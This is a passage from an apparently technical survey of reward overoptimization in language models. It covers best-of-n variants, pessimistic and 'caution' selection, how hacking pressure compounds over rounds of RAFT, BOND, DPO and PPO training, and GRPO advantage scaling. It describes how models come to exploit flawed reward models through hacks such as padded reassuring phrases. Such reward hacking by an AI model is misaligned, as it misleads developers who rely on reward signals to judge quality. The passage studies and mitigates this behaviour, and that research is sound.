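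Khalaf and colleagues tried soft best-of-n in their synthetic test with the partly reversed proxy, using 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They measured the chance that the selected answer's true reward beat a random answer's by at least 10%. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of scores, soft best-of-n with the best temperature beat best-of-n on this measure by about 10% from n of about 50 upward. Both rules used the same n in this comparison, and best-of-n had already passed its peak. With trained proxies, tuned soft best-of-n matched the peak of best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n increased.

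The temperature is harder to tune than n. HedgeTune looks for the temperature at which the covariance between the selected answer's quantile and its true reward, taken among the candidates for a prompt, is zero on average. Khalaf and colleagues report that this calculation can be numerically unstable, and the single-peak result doesn't cover temperature. In the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, no temperature was best for every kind of verifier error.

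### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-Poisson has only one setting, μ:

1. Draw a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and add 1 to get n.
2. Draw n answers and return the one with the highest proxy score.

If no scores tie, its KL divergence from the reference model is

KL = ln(μ + 1) − 1 + e^(−μ−1) · ( Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1) ) / μ

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function in numerical software. With μ = 8, which means nine samples on average, the divergence is 1.21 nats and the average quantile is 0.891. Best-of-9 has 1.31 nats and 0.900.

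A small change turns Best-of-Poisson's close match to the optimal tilted distribution into an exact one. Draw n from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and redraw if it is zero. The density of the selected quantile is then the average of n·u^(n−1) over the possible values of n:

Σ [ λⁿ / (n!·(e^λ − 1)) ] · n·u^(n−1) = λ·e^(λu) / (e^λ − 1)

The right-hand side is an exponentially tilted uniform distribution. Plain best-of-4 is already within about 0.02 nats of the optimum, so any practical gain is small.

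Neither version can improve on a well-chosen n. If a rule draws n at random, its average true reward is a weighted average of f(n), which can't exceed the peak of f. The same limit applies to soft best-of-n on quantile scores when n is large, because its output approaches the same tilted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using Best-of-Poisson to preview reinforcement learning with different KL penalties, which is a better use for it because it doesn't require training a new model for each penalty.

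### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-n sampling, a larger n helps find good answers but allows more damage from reward-model errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting that damage with a setting separate from n.

Their argument depends on coverage, which measures how readily the model already produces good answers. Let C be the average, over the answers of an ideal policy, of the ratio between that policy's probability and the reference model's. If a tenth of the model's answers are good and the ideal policy gives only those, in the same proportions, then C = 10. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at most about

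C/n + ε√n

The first term covers the risk that no sample is good enough. The second term arises because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. The mean squared error among selected answers is therefore at most nε², and the typical error is at most ε√n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the second term is 1, the full range of the reward.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has a guarantee of about ε√C, or 0.03 in this example. They prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. These are worst-case guarantees and don't predict the result for a particular reward model.

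The algorithm works as follows, with a setting β that controls the degree of caution:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(r − λ, 0) over the answers equals β.
3. Give each answer the weight w = max(r − λ, 0)/β.
4. Go through the answers in order, accept each with probability w/M, and return the first one accepted. M is the weight of an answer with the highest possible score.

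For Lambert's four answers and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.4. The answers that scored 0.7 and 0.5 have weights of 3 and 1, and the other two have weights of zero. The rule's target probabilities are therefore 75% for the first answer and 25% for the second. Weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so extreme scores have less influence. If the highest possible score is 1, M is 6, and no answer becomes more than about six times as likely, however many samples the developer draws.

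Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with about 20,000 answers per prompt. They compared it, using the best β, with best-of-n at n = 8,192. When the language model Mistral-7B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the results depended heavily on the reward model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 12% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 4%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 64% and the pessimistic rule raised it by 53%.

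This comparison tuned β but not n. When n was also well chosen, pessimistic selection and best-of-n sampling performed about equally. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the pass-or-fail rewards in their tests, since their theory predicts that a well-tuned n is nearly optimal for such rewards. The experiments therefore support using pessimistic selection to protect against a badly chosen n, but they don't show that it outperforms best-of-n sampling when n is well chosen.

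Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the claim that best-of-n is suboptimal. They object to measuring a reward model's error by squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error without changing which answer wins. They instead measure the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, and they judge methods by win rate rather than average true reward. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal and that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. They agree that a large n can still cause reward hacking, and propose a regularized variant whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Average true reward is the better measure for products where some failures are much more harmful than others, because win rate counts a slightly worse answer and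 a dangerous one as equal losses.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects an answer for each prompt. It estimates how densely proxy scores cluster near the maximum and selects more conservatively when many answers are close to it. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. But the distribution of proxy scores doesn't show which high scores are wrong, so the method may be too cautious when the reward model is accurate and not cautious enough when it is poor.

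### The "caution" method

InferenceTimePessimism limits the output distribution as a whole. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar, since reward models tend to be less reliable on them:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the language model to a set of training prompts. No labels are needed.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record its internal activations at a chosen layer.
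3. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations from the text.
4. At run time, measure the predictor's squared error on each candidate. A large error means that the answer is unlike the ordinary ones.
5. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy score, and return the answer with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and scored them with the reward model that did worst in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested n up to 512 on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows percentage accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

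| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised the best accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. The gain in best accuracy is better evidence than a comparison with an untuned n, because it shows that caution beat best-of-n even at its peak. Caution reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because accuracy with the combined score still fell at large n on all three tests. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The large gains on those tests partly reflect how poor the reward model was.

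The larger predictor networks had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but selected answers slightly less accurately, with a peak accuracy of about 80% compared with about 82%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had become good at reproducing unfamiliar answers too. Accuracy was also lower when the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations. It was at most 74.9% at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test.

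In two of their examples, caution moved a long, wrong answer from first in the reward model's ranking of 1,000 answers to 996th, and a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer lacked the final line that the prompt had asked for, while the correct one included it, so some of the improvement may come from detecting bad formatting, which a few lines of code could do. Caution is likely to miss a hack written in the model's usual style, and it may reject an unusual but excellent answer.

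### What each method needs

| Method | Use of true-reward labels | Extra model | Settings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower n | find the peak | none | n | fewer chances to find an excellent answer |
| HedgeTune | solve for the peak | none | none of its own | may return the lowest point of the curve |
| Soft best-of-n | set the temperature | none | n and T | extreme scores dominate unless converted to quantiles |
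| Best-of-Poisson | set the average number of samples | none | μ | cannot beat the best fixed n |
| InferenceTimePessimism | set β | none | β, with n as large as the budget allows | too conservative with a good reward model |
| Caution | set the penalty's weight | a small predictor | weight and n | misses familiar-looking hacks |

A calibrated n is the sensible starting point for most developers because it requires no new software and the other rules have rarely beaten it. Caution is worth testing when true reward peaks at a small n and the wrong answers that win look unusual. InferenceTimePessimism makes more sense when n must vary, for example with available computing power, because β can stay fixed.

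### Rare harmful answers

An average over a few hundred prompts can miss a harmful answer that is rare but scores well. Suppose a model produces such an answer once in 100,000 samples. Best-of-64 could return it up to 64 times as often, or about once in 1,560 replies. In a service that handles a million prompts a day, harmful replies could rise from 10 a day to 640. The 400 winners at n = 64 in the worked example would have at most a 23% chance of including one. Finding no harmful answers among those 400 would rule out only rates above about 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

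Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know the n at which overoptimization begins, especially for individual prompts, so they use a rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. With M = 6, the harmful answer would appear at most about six times as often as before, but setting n = 6 would impose the same limit. Caution protects differently. It can penalize a harmful answer that no labeller has seen, but only if the answer looks unfamiliar.

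A developer can also use the limit on best-of-n directly. If a share p of the model's unselected answers is harmful, at most np of the answers users see will be harmful. With p at 1 in 100,000 and a tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, n should be no more than 10, regardless of the calibration curve. Estimating p requires checking many unselected answers, but the check doesn't have to be repeated for different values of n.

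The developer can also search for harmful answers among those with the highest proxy scores. Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 400 prompts and labelling the five highest-scoring answers to each prompt takes only 2,000 labels. The four million answers would contain about 40 of the harmful ones, and the labels would go to the answers that a large n is most likely to select. The search can still miss harmful answers that appear only on kinds of prompts outside the test set, so the developer also needs to check samples of the replies that users receive.

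## How pressure builds up over rounds of training

Best-of-n sampling at run time draws every reply from the same unchanged model, whereas each round of training starts from the model that the previous round produced. Several rounds of training with a small n can therefore add up to the same pressure as a very large n at run time.

### Repeated rounds of best-of-n

Suppose a developer draws n answers to each prompt, trains the model until it exactly reproduces the distribution of the highest-scoring answers, and repeats this with the same reward model. Let u again be an answer's proxy quantile among the reference model's answers, and assume no scores tie.

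1. After one round, an answer lies below u with probability u^n, because all n draws had to lie below u.
2. In the second round, the n draws come from the new model, so each lies below u with probability u^n. The winner lies below u with probability (u^n)^n = u^(n²).
3. Repeating the argument gives u^(n^t) after t rounds.
4. One round of best-of-n^t has the same distribution, so putting n^t into the earlier KL formula gives

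   KL = t·ln n − 1 + 1/n^t

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n in one round | KL, in nats | Answers drawn per prompt, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 20 |

The KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, but only with the logarithm of n. Ten rounds of best-of-2 have the same effect as five rounds of best-of-4. Over five rounds, raising n from 4 to 8 multiplies the equivalent single-round n by 32.

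In this ideal case, a developer can predict the effect of training from a run-time curve of true reward. In the worked example of calibration, two perfect rounds of best-of-4 would end near the peak, and a third would lose almost half of the true reward. A fourth would reduce the true reward to 0.12, below the 0.19 of a single random answer. An n that is safely below the hacking threshold at run time can therefore lead to hacking within a few rounds of training.

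The same rule applies when a developer trains a model and then selects among its answers at run time. Best-of-16 from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-64 is equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the reference model, so an n calibrated before training no longer applies. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which best-of-n gives worse results at large n after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Its remedy is to train the model to maximize the reward of the best of k samples. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach that keeps best-of-n at run time and applies the training loss to the answer that best-of-n returns.

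### Ties and imperfect imitation

The n^t rule still holds when scores tie, if the software breaks ties at random, but the KL formula then overestimates the divergence. Suppose the reward is pass or fail and the model passes 10% of the time. Three perfect rounds of best-of-4 raise the pass rate to 34%, then 81%, then 99.9%. After that, the divergence stays near its ceiling of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, while the formula's estimate keeps rising by 1.39 nats per round.

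Ties also limit how common a hack can become. If one in ten of the passing answers is a hack, hacks start at 1% of all answers and level off at 10%, because selection doesn't favour them over honest passes. If a reward model scored the same hack above every honest answer, the hack's share of all answers would rise from 1% to 47% after three rounds and 92% after four.

Imperfect imitation can make the pressure either weaker or stronger than the n^t rule implies. Best-of-n winners score higher than ordinary answers, and their scores vary less. A model might learn the higher average without the narrower spread. Best-of-n in the next round would then select more extreme answers than it would after perfect imitation. The table compares the two cases for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.

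| Rounds of best-of-4 | Average score, perfect imitation | KL | Average score, spread unchanged | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 3.09 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 5.93 | 5.15 | 13.2 |

When the spread stays the same, the KL divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds. A model can also learn only part of the increase in the average, in which case pressure builds up more slowly than under the n^t rule.

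### Fine-tuning on the winners

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested repeated fine-tuning on the top-scoring answer to each prompt in *RAFT*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on good answers from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data. In each round, they drew n answers to each of 2,048 prompts and trained the model for two passes over the top-scoring answers. They repeated this until the reward stopped rising.

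| n per round | Final proxy reward (starting from 0.77) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.18 |
| 16 | 2.25 |
| 32 | 2.33 |

Drawing four times as many answers per prompt increased the total gain by only about 11%. Runs with n = 16 and n = 32 needed 10 to 12 rounds, compared with 15 to 18 for n = 8. Because larger groups needed fewer rounds, going from n = 8 to n = 32 in a separate set of runs increased the training time only from 5 hours to about 7.

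These models fell far short of perfect imitation. Fifteen rounds of perfectly imitating best-of-8 would be equivalent to best-of-n with n at about 35 trillion. In the runs at a sampling temperature of 1, the final reward was 2.14, while best-of-8 from the starting model achieved 2.48. If scores are roughly normal, the trained model was only about as good as best-of-5. The comparison is approximate because the two rewards may come from different prompts, but the gap from perfect imitation is still very large. A likely reason is that a single winning answer shows little about what made it win, so the model learns only part of the pattern and applies it imperfectly to new prompts.

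Human evaluators in Dong and colleagues' study also compared the models on 100 prompts, preferring the n = 32 model on 40, the n = 8 model on 24, and neither on the rest. True reward therefore seems to have risen with proxy reward over this range, though 100 prompts are too few to detect rare hacks. RAFT makes inspection fairly easy because the developer can read the selected answers before training on them.

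A developer can add a KL penalty to RAFT by ranking answers on proxy reward minus β times the log-ratio of each answer's probabilities under the current and reference models. With n = 8, raising β from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

RAFT can also train one model on answers selected from another model's samples. GPT-Neo, a smaller model than LLaMA, reached a proxy reward of 0.74 when trained on LLaMA's selected answers, compared with 0.21 when trained on its own. When GPT-Neo learns from LLaMA, n no longer limits how far GPT-Neo moves, because LLaMA's selected answers may be ones GPT-Neo would almost never have written.

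### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Some methods try to reproduce the best-of-n distribution more closely, so that one answer from the trained model is as good as the best of n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, combine two measures of the mismatch:

- KL(best-of-n ‖ model) is large when the model rarely gives answers that best-of-n often returns. Fine-tuning on the winners minimizes this measure.
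- KL(model ‖ best-of-n) is large when the model often gives answers that best-of-n rarely returns. Minimizing this measure is equivalent to reinforcement learning with ln u as the reward and a KL penalty of β = 1/(n − 1).

The second measure gives a much larger penalty when training makes a rare hack common. Suppose the reference model produces a hack once in a million answers, so best-of-8 returns it at most 8 times in a million, but a trained model produces it 10% of the time. If the trained model otherwise matches best-of-8, the first measure is only about 0.11 nats, while the second is at least 0.85. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* minimizes only the second measure. Sessa and colleagues found that using only one measure left the other high, and that an equal mixture of the two kept both low in summarization tests with n = 8.

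BOND also uses the n^t rule to avoid choosing a large n in advance. In its iterative version, the model learns to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 samples from an anchor, a copy of itself refreshed every 1,000 steps. The reward kept rising with this moving anchor, but when the anchor stayed fixed at the reference model, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller n. Iterative training with n = 2 or n = 4 achieved nearly the same reward at a given KL divergence as one-round training with n = 4, 8 or 16.

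J-BOND, the version Google used to train its Gemma 1.1 models, fixes n at 2 and moves the anchor slightly at every step. Its KL divergence grew linearly during training, as the formula for repeated rounds predicts. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, it achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than RLOO with G = 2 at any of four KL penalties. The developer doesn't have to choose a final n but still has to decide when to stop training. The tests measured proxy reward, so they don't show when hacking would begin.

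Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND resists reward hacking better than ordinary reinforcement learning because it uses ranks instead of raw scores and mainly teaches the model to avoid bad answers. Ranks prevent a single extreme score from dominating an update, but the top-ranked answers still gain the most probability, even if they are hacks.

### Building preference pairs from the best and worst answers

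Fine-tuning on the winners discards the other answers, but direct preference optimization (DPO) uses some of them by training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It doesn't use a separate reward model during training. Instead, it trains the model to increase the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. A common recipe draws about five answers to each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one.

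A larger n makes the difference between the two answers much larger. Gui and colleagues, the developers of BoNBoN, calculated how large the gap between the two rises should be if the model is to imitate best-of-n. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1), so the gap is (n − 1)·(ln u_best − ln u_worst). On average, ln u is −1/n for the best of n answers and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average gap is therefore

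(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

| n | Average gap, in nats | Part from raising the best answer | Part from lowering the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 18.2 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| 16 | 49.8 | 1.8 | 47.9 |

Almost all of the gap comes from making bad answers less likely. A loss that depends only on the gap can therefore reach its target even as the good answer also becomes less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not be in the training data. In Gui and colleagues' experiments with n = 8, it tended to go to very long answers.

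BoNBoN prevents this by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the winner to the loss. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, fine-tuning on the winners alone improved the model only slightly, and the combined loss came closest to real best-of-8 sampling. Standard DPO could match BoNBoN's win rate, but some of the DPO models wrote answers nearly twice as long, and the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect this change. The same reward model chose the training answers and judged the results, so this experiment can't show whether BoNBoN reduces reward hacking.

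Developers can also use best-of-n pairs to train the reward model itself. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger n makes each comparison clearer but narrows the range of comparisons. In an idealized version where the best of n is compared with an independently drawn worst of n, the learned score is (n − 1)·ln(u/(1 − u)) plus a constant, where u is now the quantile of true reward. With unlimited data and a judge who makes no mistakes, this score ranks answers correctly for every n. With limited data, the reward model may see few comparisons between answers of similar quality. Both answers in a best-and-worst pair come from the better half of the model's answers 25% of the time with n = 2, but only once in 65,536 pairs with n = 16.

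Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger n when preference labels are scarce and a smaller n when generating answers is the bottleneck. They also recommend shaping the distribution of candidate answers so that many fall between the answers the reward model will later have to tell apart. This matters for reward hacking because best-of-n and reinforcement learning both depend on the reward model to rank good answers correctly. A reward model that has mostly learned to tell excellent answers from terrible ones may be unreliable at ranking good answers.

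#### When more candidates bring in more false positives

On mathematics problems, a larger n also changes which problems enter the training data. A problem supplies no preferred answer if all of the model's answers fail the check, so drawing more answers adds harder problems. A pass on a hard problem is more likely to be a checker error than a pass on an easy one. If the checker passes 2% of wrong answers, false passes make up 2% of all passes when the model is right half the time, 28% when it is right 5% of the time, and 66% when it is right 1% of the time.

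Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested this prediction by having human experts examine answers that had passed an automatic check:

| Attempts needed to get both a pass and a fail | False positives, according to the experts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Two language models that judged the same answers found far fewer errors. In the hardest group, they reported error rates of 24% and 13%, so a developer who relied on such a judge would have underestimated how common the errors were.

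Rao and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of DPO. The preferred answer had the highest verifier score, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the failures.

| n | Training pairs | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | none | 17.9 |
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 |

Tripling the number of pairs didn't help and may have done some harm. The differences of about one point are not much larger than the variation between runs, so the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that the extra answers didn't help.

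Besides false positives, another possible cause is that making a correct answer common requires a larger shift if it starts out rare. Raising its probability to 90% takes at least 0.37 nats from a starting probability of one in two, and at least 2.18 nats from one in sixteen. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Rao and colleagues propose PACE, which draws only two answers per problem. If both fail, PACE shows the model a failed attempt and the correct result and asks it to repair the reasoning. It keeps the repair only if the model can reach the correct result from the repaired reasoning with the final answer removed. It then pairs the repaired answer with the failed one. PACE scored 22.2 on the same tests and took a fifth as long per problem as n = 16. It beat plain DPO with n = 2 by only half a point on this model.

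### Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model

In the same gold-model experiments that produced the best-of-n curves, Gao and colleagues also trained models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm whose updates limit how quickly the model changes. With d = √KL again, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

The values of α and β differ from those in the best-of-n fit. α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β fell as the proxy grew. The equation can't be right near the start of training, because it implies an infinite slope at d = 0. Other forms without this problem predicted later results less well or needed an extra parameter.

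The gold reward peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero, and its value there is β·d*. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 20 nats, with a gold reward of 0.90. At x times the distance d*, the fitted reward is x·(1 − ln x) times its peak value, whatever α and β are.

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer who stops after half the steps needed to reach the peak would still get about 85% of the maximum gain. Training for twice as many steps as the peak requires would leave 61% of the gain, and training for 2.7 times as many would leave none. These percentages are only as reliable as the fit, but they suggest that stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late.

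A simple model explains the quadratic growth. If each step multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(c·r), where r is its proxy reward and c is a small constant, then t steps multiply it by exp(c·t·r). For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the divergence is (c·t·σ)²/2. The average score rises by the same amount at every step while the spread stays the same, as in the earlier example of a model that learned the higher average but not the narrower spread.

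PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and more before the gold reward began to fall. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. At first, PPO gained less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but it later reached a higher peak.

#### The effect of a KL penalty

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward that PPO could reach at a given KL divergence, but it didn't measurably raise the gold reward. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, a run with a penalty can have a higher proxy reward without being better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it doesn't show that KL penalties are useless in general.

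#### Refreshing the reward model

All of these runs used one fixed reward model. Developers can instead collect new preferences and retrain the reward model at intervals. Suppose they do this k times, α and β stay the same, and each stage covers a distance of d/k. Adding up k copies of the fitted equation gives

R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

The gain from refreshing the reward model over k stages is β·d·ln k. With β = 0.2 and d = 4, four stages would add about 1.1 to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become too short. But it suggests that the number of rounds since the last reward-model update matters more than the total number of rounds.

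### Similar curves in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL regularization. GPT-4 judged whether the summaries were better than those in the dataset.

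As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak regularization, it peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated examples can't be the cause of the decline. The decline began almost immediately in the smallest model, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't remove the decline.

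The PPO equation fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the same form as the best-of-n equation, fitted about as well. The results support a common pattern in which win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show that DPO follows the PPO equation. Rafailov and colleagues also found that neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well, so a developer has to judge generated answers from several checkpoints to find the peak.

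### Comparing an n with a training run

Because PPO uses so much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, a developer who wants to compare a training run with a value of n should match them by proxy reward:

1. Choose prompts that neither the language model nor the reward model has trained on.
2. Draw a pool of answers from the reference model and use the subset estimator to plot average proxy reward against n.
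3. Draw answers from the trained model at the same sampling settings, and average their proxy reward before subtracting any KL penalty.
4. Find the n at which best-of-n has the same average proxy reward.
5. Compare the true reward of best-of-n at that n with the true reward of the trained model.

If proxy scores are normally distributed and training has raised their average by 1.77 standard deviations, the gain equals that of best-of-16, which has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. But if the trained model has moved 20 nats, matching by KL divergence gives an n of about 1.3 billion.

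KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing methods or setups because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Training might alter its punctuation or choice of synonyms, which would increase the divergence without changing the proxy or true reward. A small, targeted change could also have a large effect on behaviour at a low divergence. KL divergence is still useful for tracking progress within one method and one setup.

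Matching by proxy reward is also only approximate. The comparison by Gao and colleagues covers one family of models and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a KL penalty would make the trained model look better than it is. A match may even be impossible to measure, because an increase of four standard deviations would require an n of nearly 20,000.

### Why training can find different hacks

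Even at the same proxy reward, a trained model can produce hacks that best-of-n would almost never return. Best-of-n selects among the reference model's answers, so it can make any answer at most n times as likely. With n = 64, a hack that appears in one of every million reference-model replies would appear in at most one in about 15,600. Ten rounds of training, each perfectly reproducing best-of-4 sampling from the previous round's model, could raise the same hack to 65% of replies.

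Training can only reinforce a hack that appears in its samples. A round that draws four answers to each of 2,048 prompts has less than a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million hack. But training can also approach a hack gradually, without the model ever having to produce an answer that is very unusual for it at that point. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to answers with reassuring phrases, and the reference model sometimes writes one but never ten in a row. Best-of-n might return an answer with two or three. Training on such answers makes two or three phrases normal, so the next round may include answers with four or five, and later rounds can go further.

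In the earlier example with an unchanged spread, five rounds of best-of-4 raised the average score to 5.15 standard deviations above the reference model's. About half of the trained model's answers would score at least that high, compared with about one in eight million of the reference model's. The reward model is therefore probably scoring answers unlike any in its training data.

A best-of-n test is therefore more useful as a warning than as a safety check. If true reward falls at a modest n, the reward model already gives its highest scores to bad answers among those the reference model writes, and training against it will probably reinforce the same errors. The test takes much less compute than a training run, so it is also a sensible way to reject weak reward models early. If true reward keeps rising up to n = 64, training may still reinforce rare hacks that the test missed, or lower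 true reward once proxy reward passes the best-of-64 level.

Best-of-n also cannot predict the training step at which hacking will begin, because that depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and how the model generalizes. Its run-time curve can still be a baseline once training has started. If a checkpoint has much lower true reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, the model may have learned hacks that the reference model rarely produces. A small shortfall early in training is weaker evidence, because the PPO runs started slightly below best-of-n and later overtook it.

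## What group size does to a single RLOO or GRPO update

On average, the group size G doesn't affect how strongly an RLOO update reinforces a hack, but it does affect GRPO updates, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a hack appears in 1% of answers, GRPO reinforces it on average about 4.5 times as strongly at G = 64 as at G = 4.

### The average RLOO update

Let sᵢ be the direction in which to change the model's weights to make answer i more likely. An RLOO update is the average of Aᵢ·sᵢ over the group, where Aᵢ is the advantage. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that an average over pairs of answers gives the same update:

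RLOO update = average over all pairs of ½ · (rᵢ − rⱼ) · (sᵢ − sⱼ)

A group of 2 has one pair, and a group of 64 has 2,016. Each pair is two independent answers from the same model, so every pair has the same expected value, and so does the average of any number of pairs. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves the same result from the independence of the answers and the fact that sᵢ averages to zero over all the answers the model might write.

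Zhou and colleagues show that a larger G reduces noise: for one prompt, the mean squared error of the update falls roughly as 1/G. A smaller part of the error, which comes from estimating the baseline, falls as 1/G². The mean squared advantage is twice what it would be with a perfect baseline at G = 2, but only 14% higher at G = 8 and 1.6% higher at G = 64. With a fixed number of rollouts, a larger G also means fewer prompts, which adds noise from the choice of prompts, so the best G is neither very small nor very large.

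Subtracting the mean of the whole group, as GRPO does, changes little by itself:

rᵢ − (mean of all G rewards) = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards)

The average update is therefore (G − 1)/G times RLOO's. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the learning rate absorbs this factor in practice. The factor is 0.75 at G = 4 and 0.98 at G = 64, so raising G from 4 to 64 makes the average update 31% larger. This version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, is called Dr. GRPO.

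### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardizing RLOO's advantages gives exactly GRPO's. Suppose k of the G answers have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0.

1. The group mean is k/G, so each rewarded answer is (G − k)/G above it.
2. The standard deviation, with the squared deviations divided by G − 1, is √( k(G − k) / (G(G − 1)) ).
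3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives each rewarded answer an advantage of

   √( (G − 1)(G − k) / (Gk) )

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula to decide which answers should get an expensive second check. At G = 16, a rewarded answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one, 1.68 if four answers are rewarded, 0.97 if eight are and 0.25 if fifteen are.

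When only one answer in a group of G is rewarded, its advantage is (G − 1)/√G. Li and colleagues prove that this is the largest advantage possible in a group of that size, whatever the rewards are. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage would be smaller by a factor of √G, which is 2.8 at G = 8 and 8 at G = 64. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives similar estimates.

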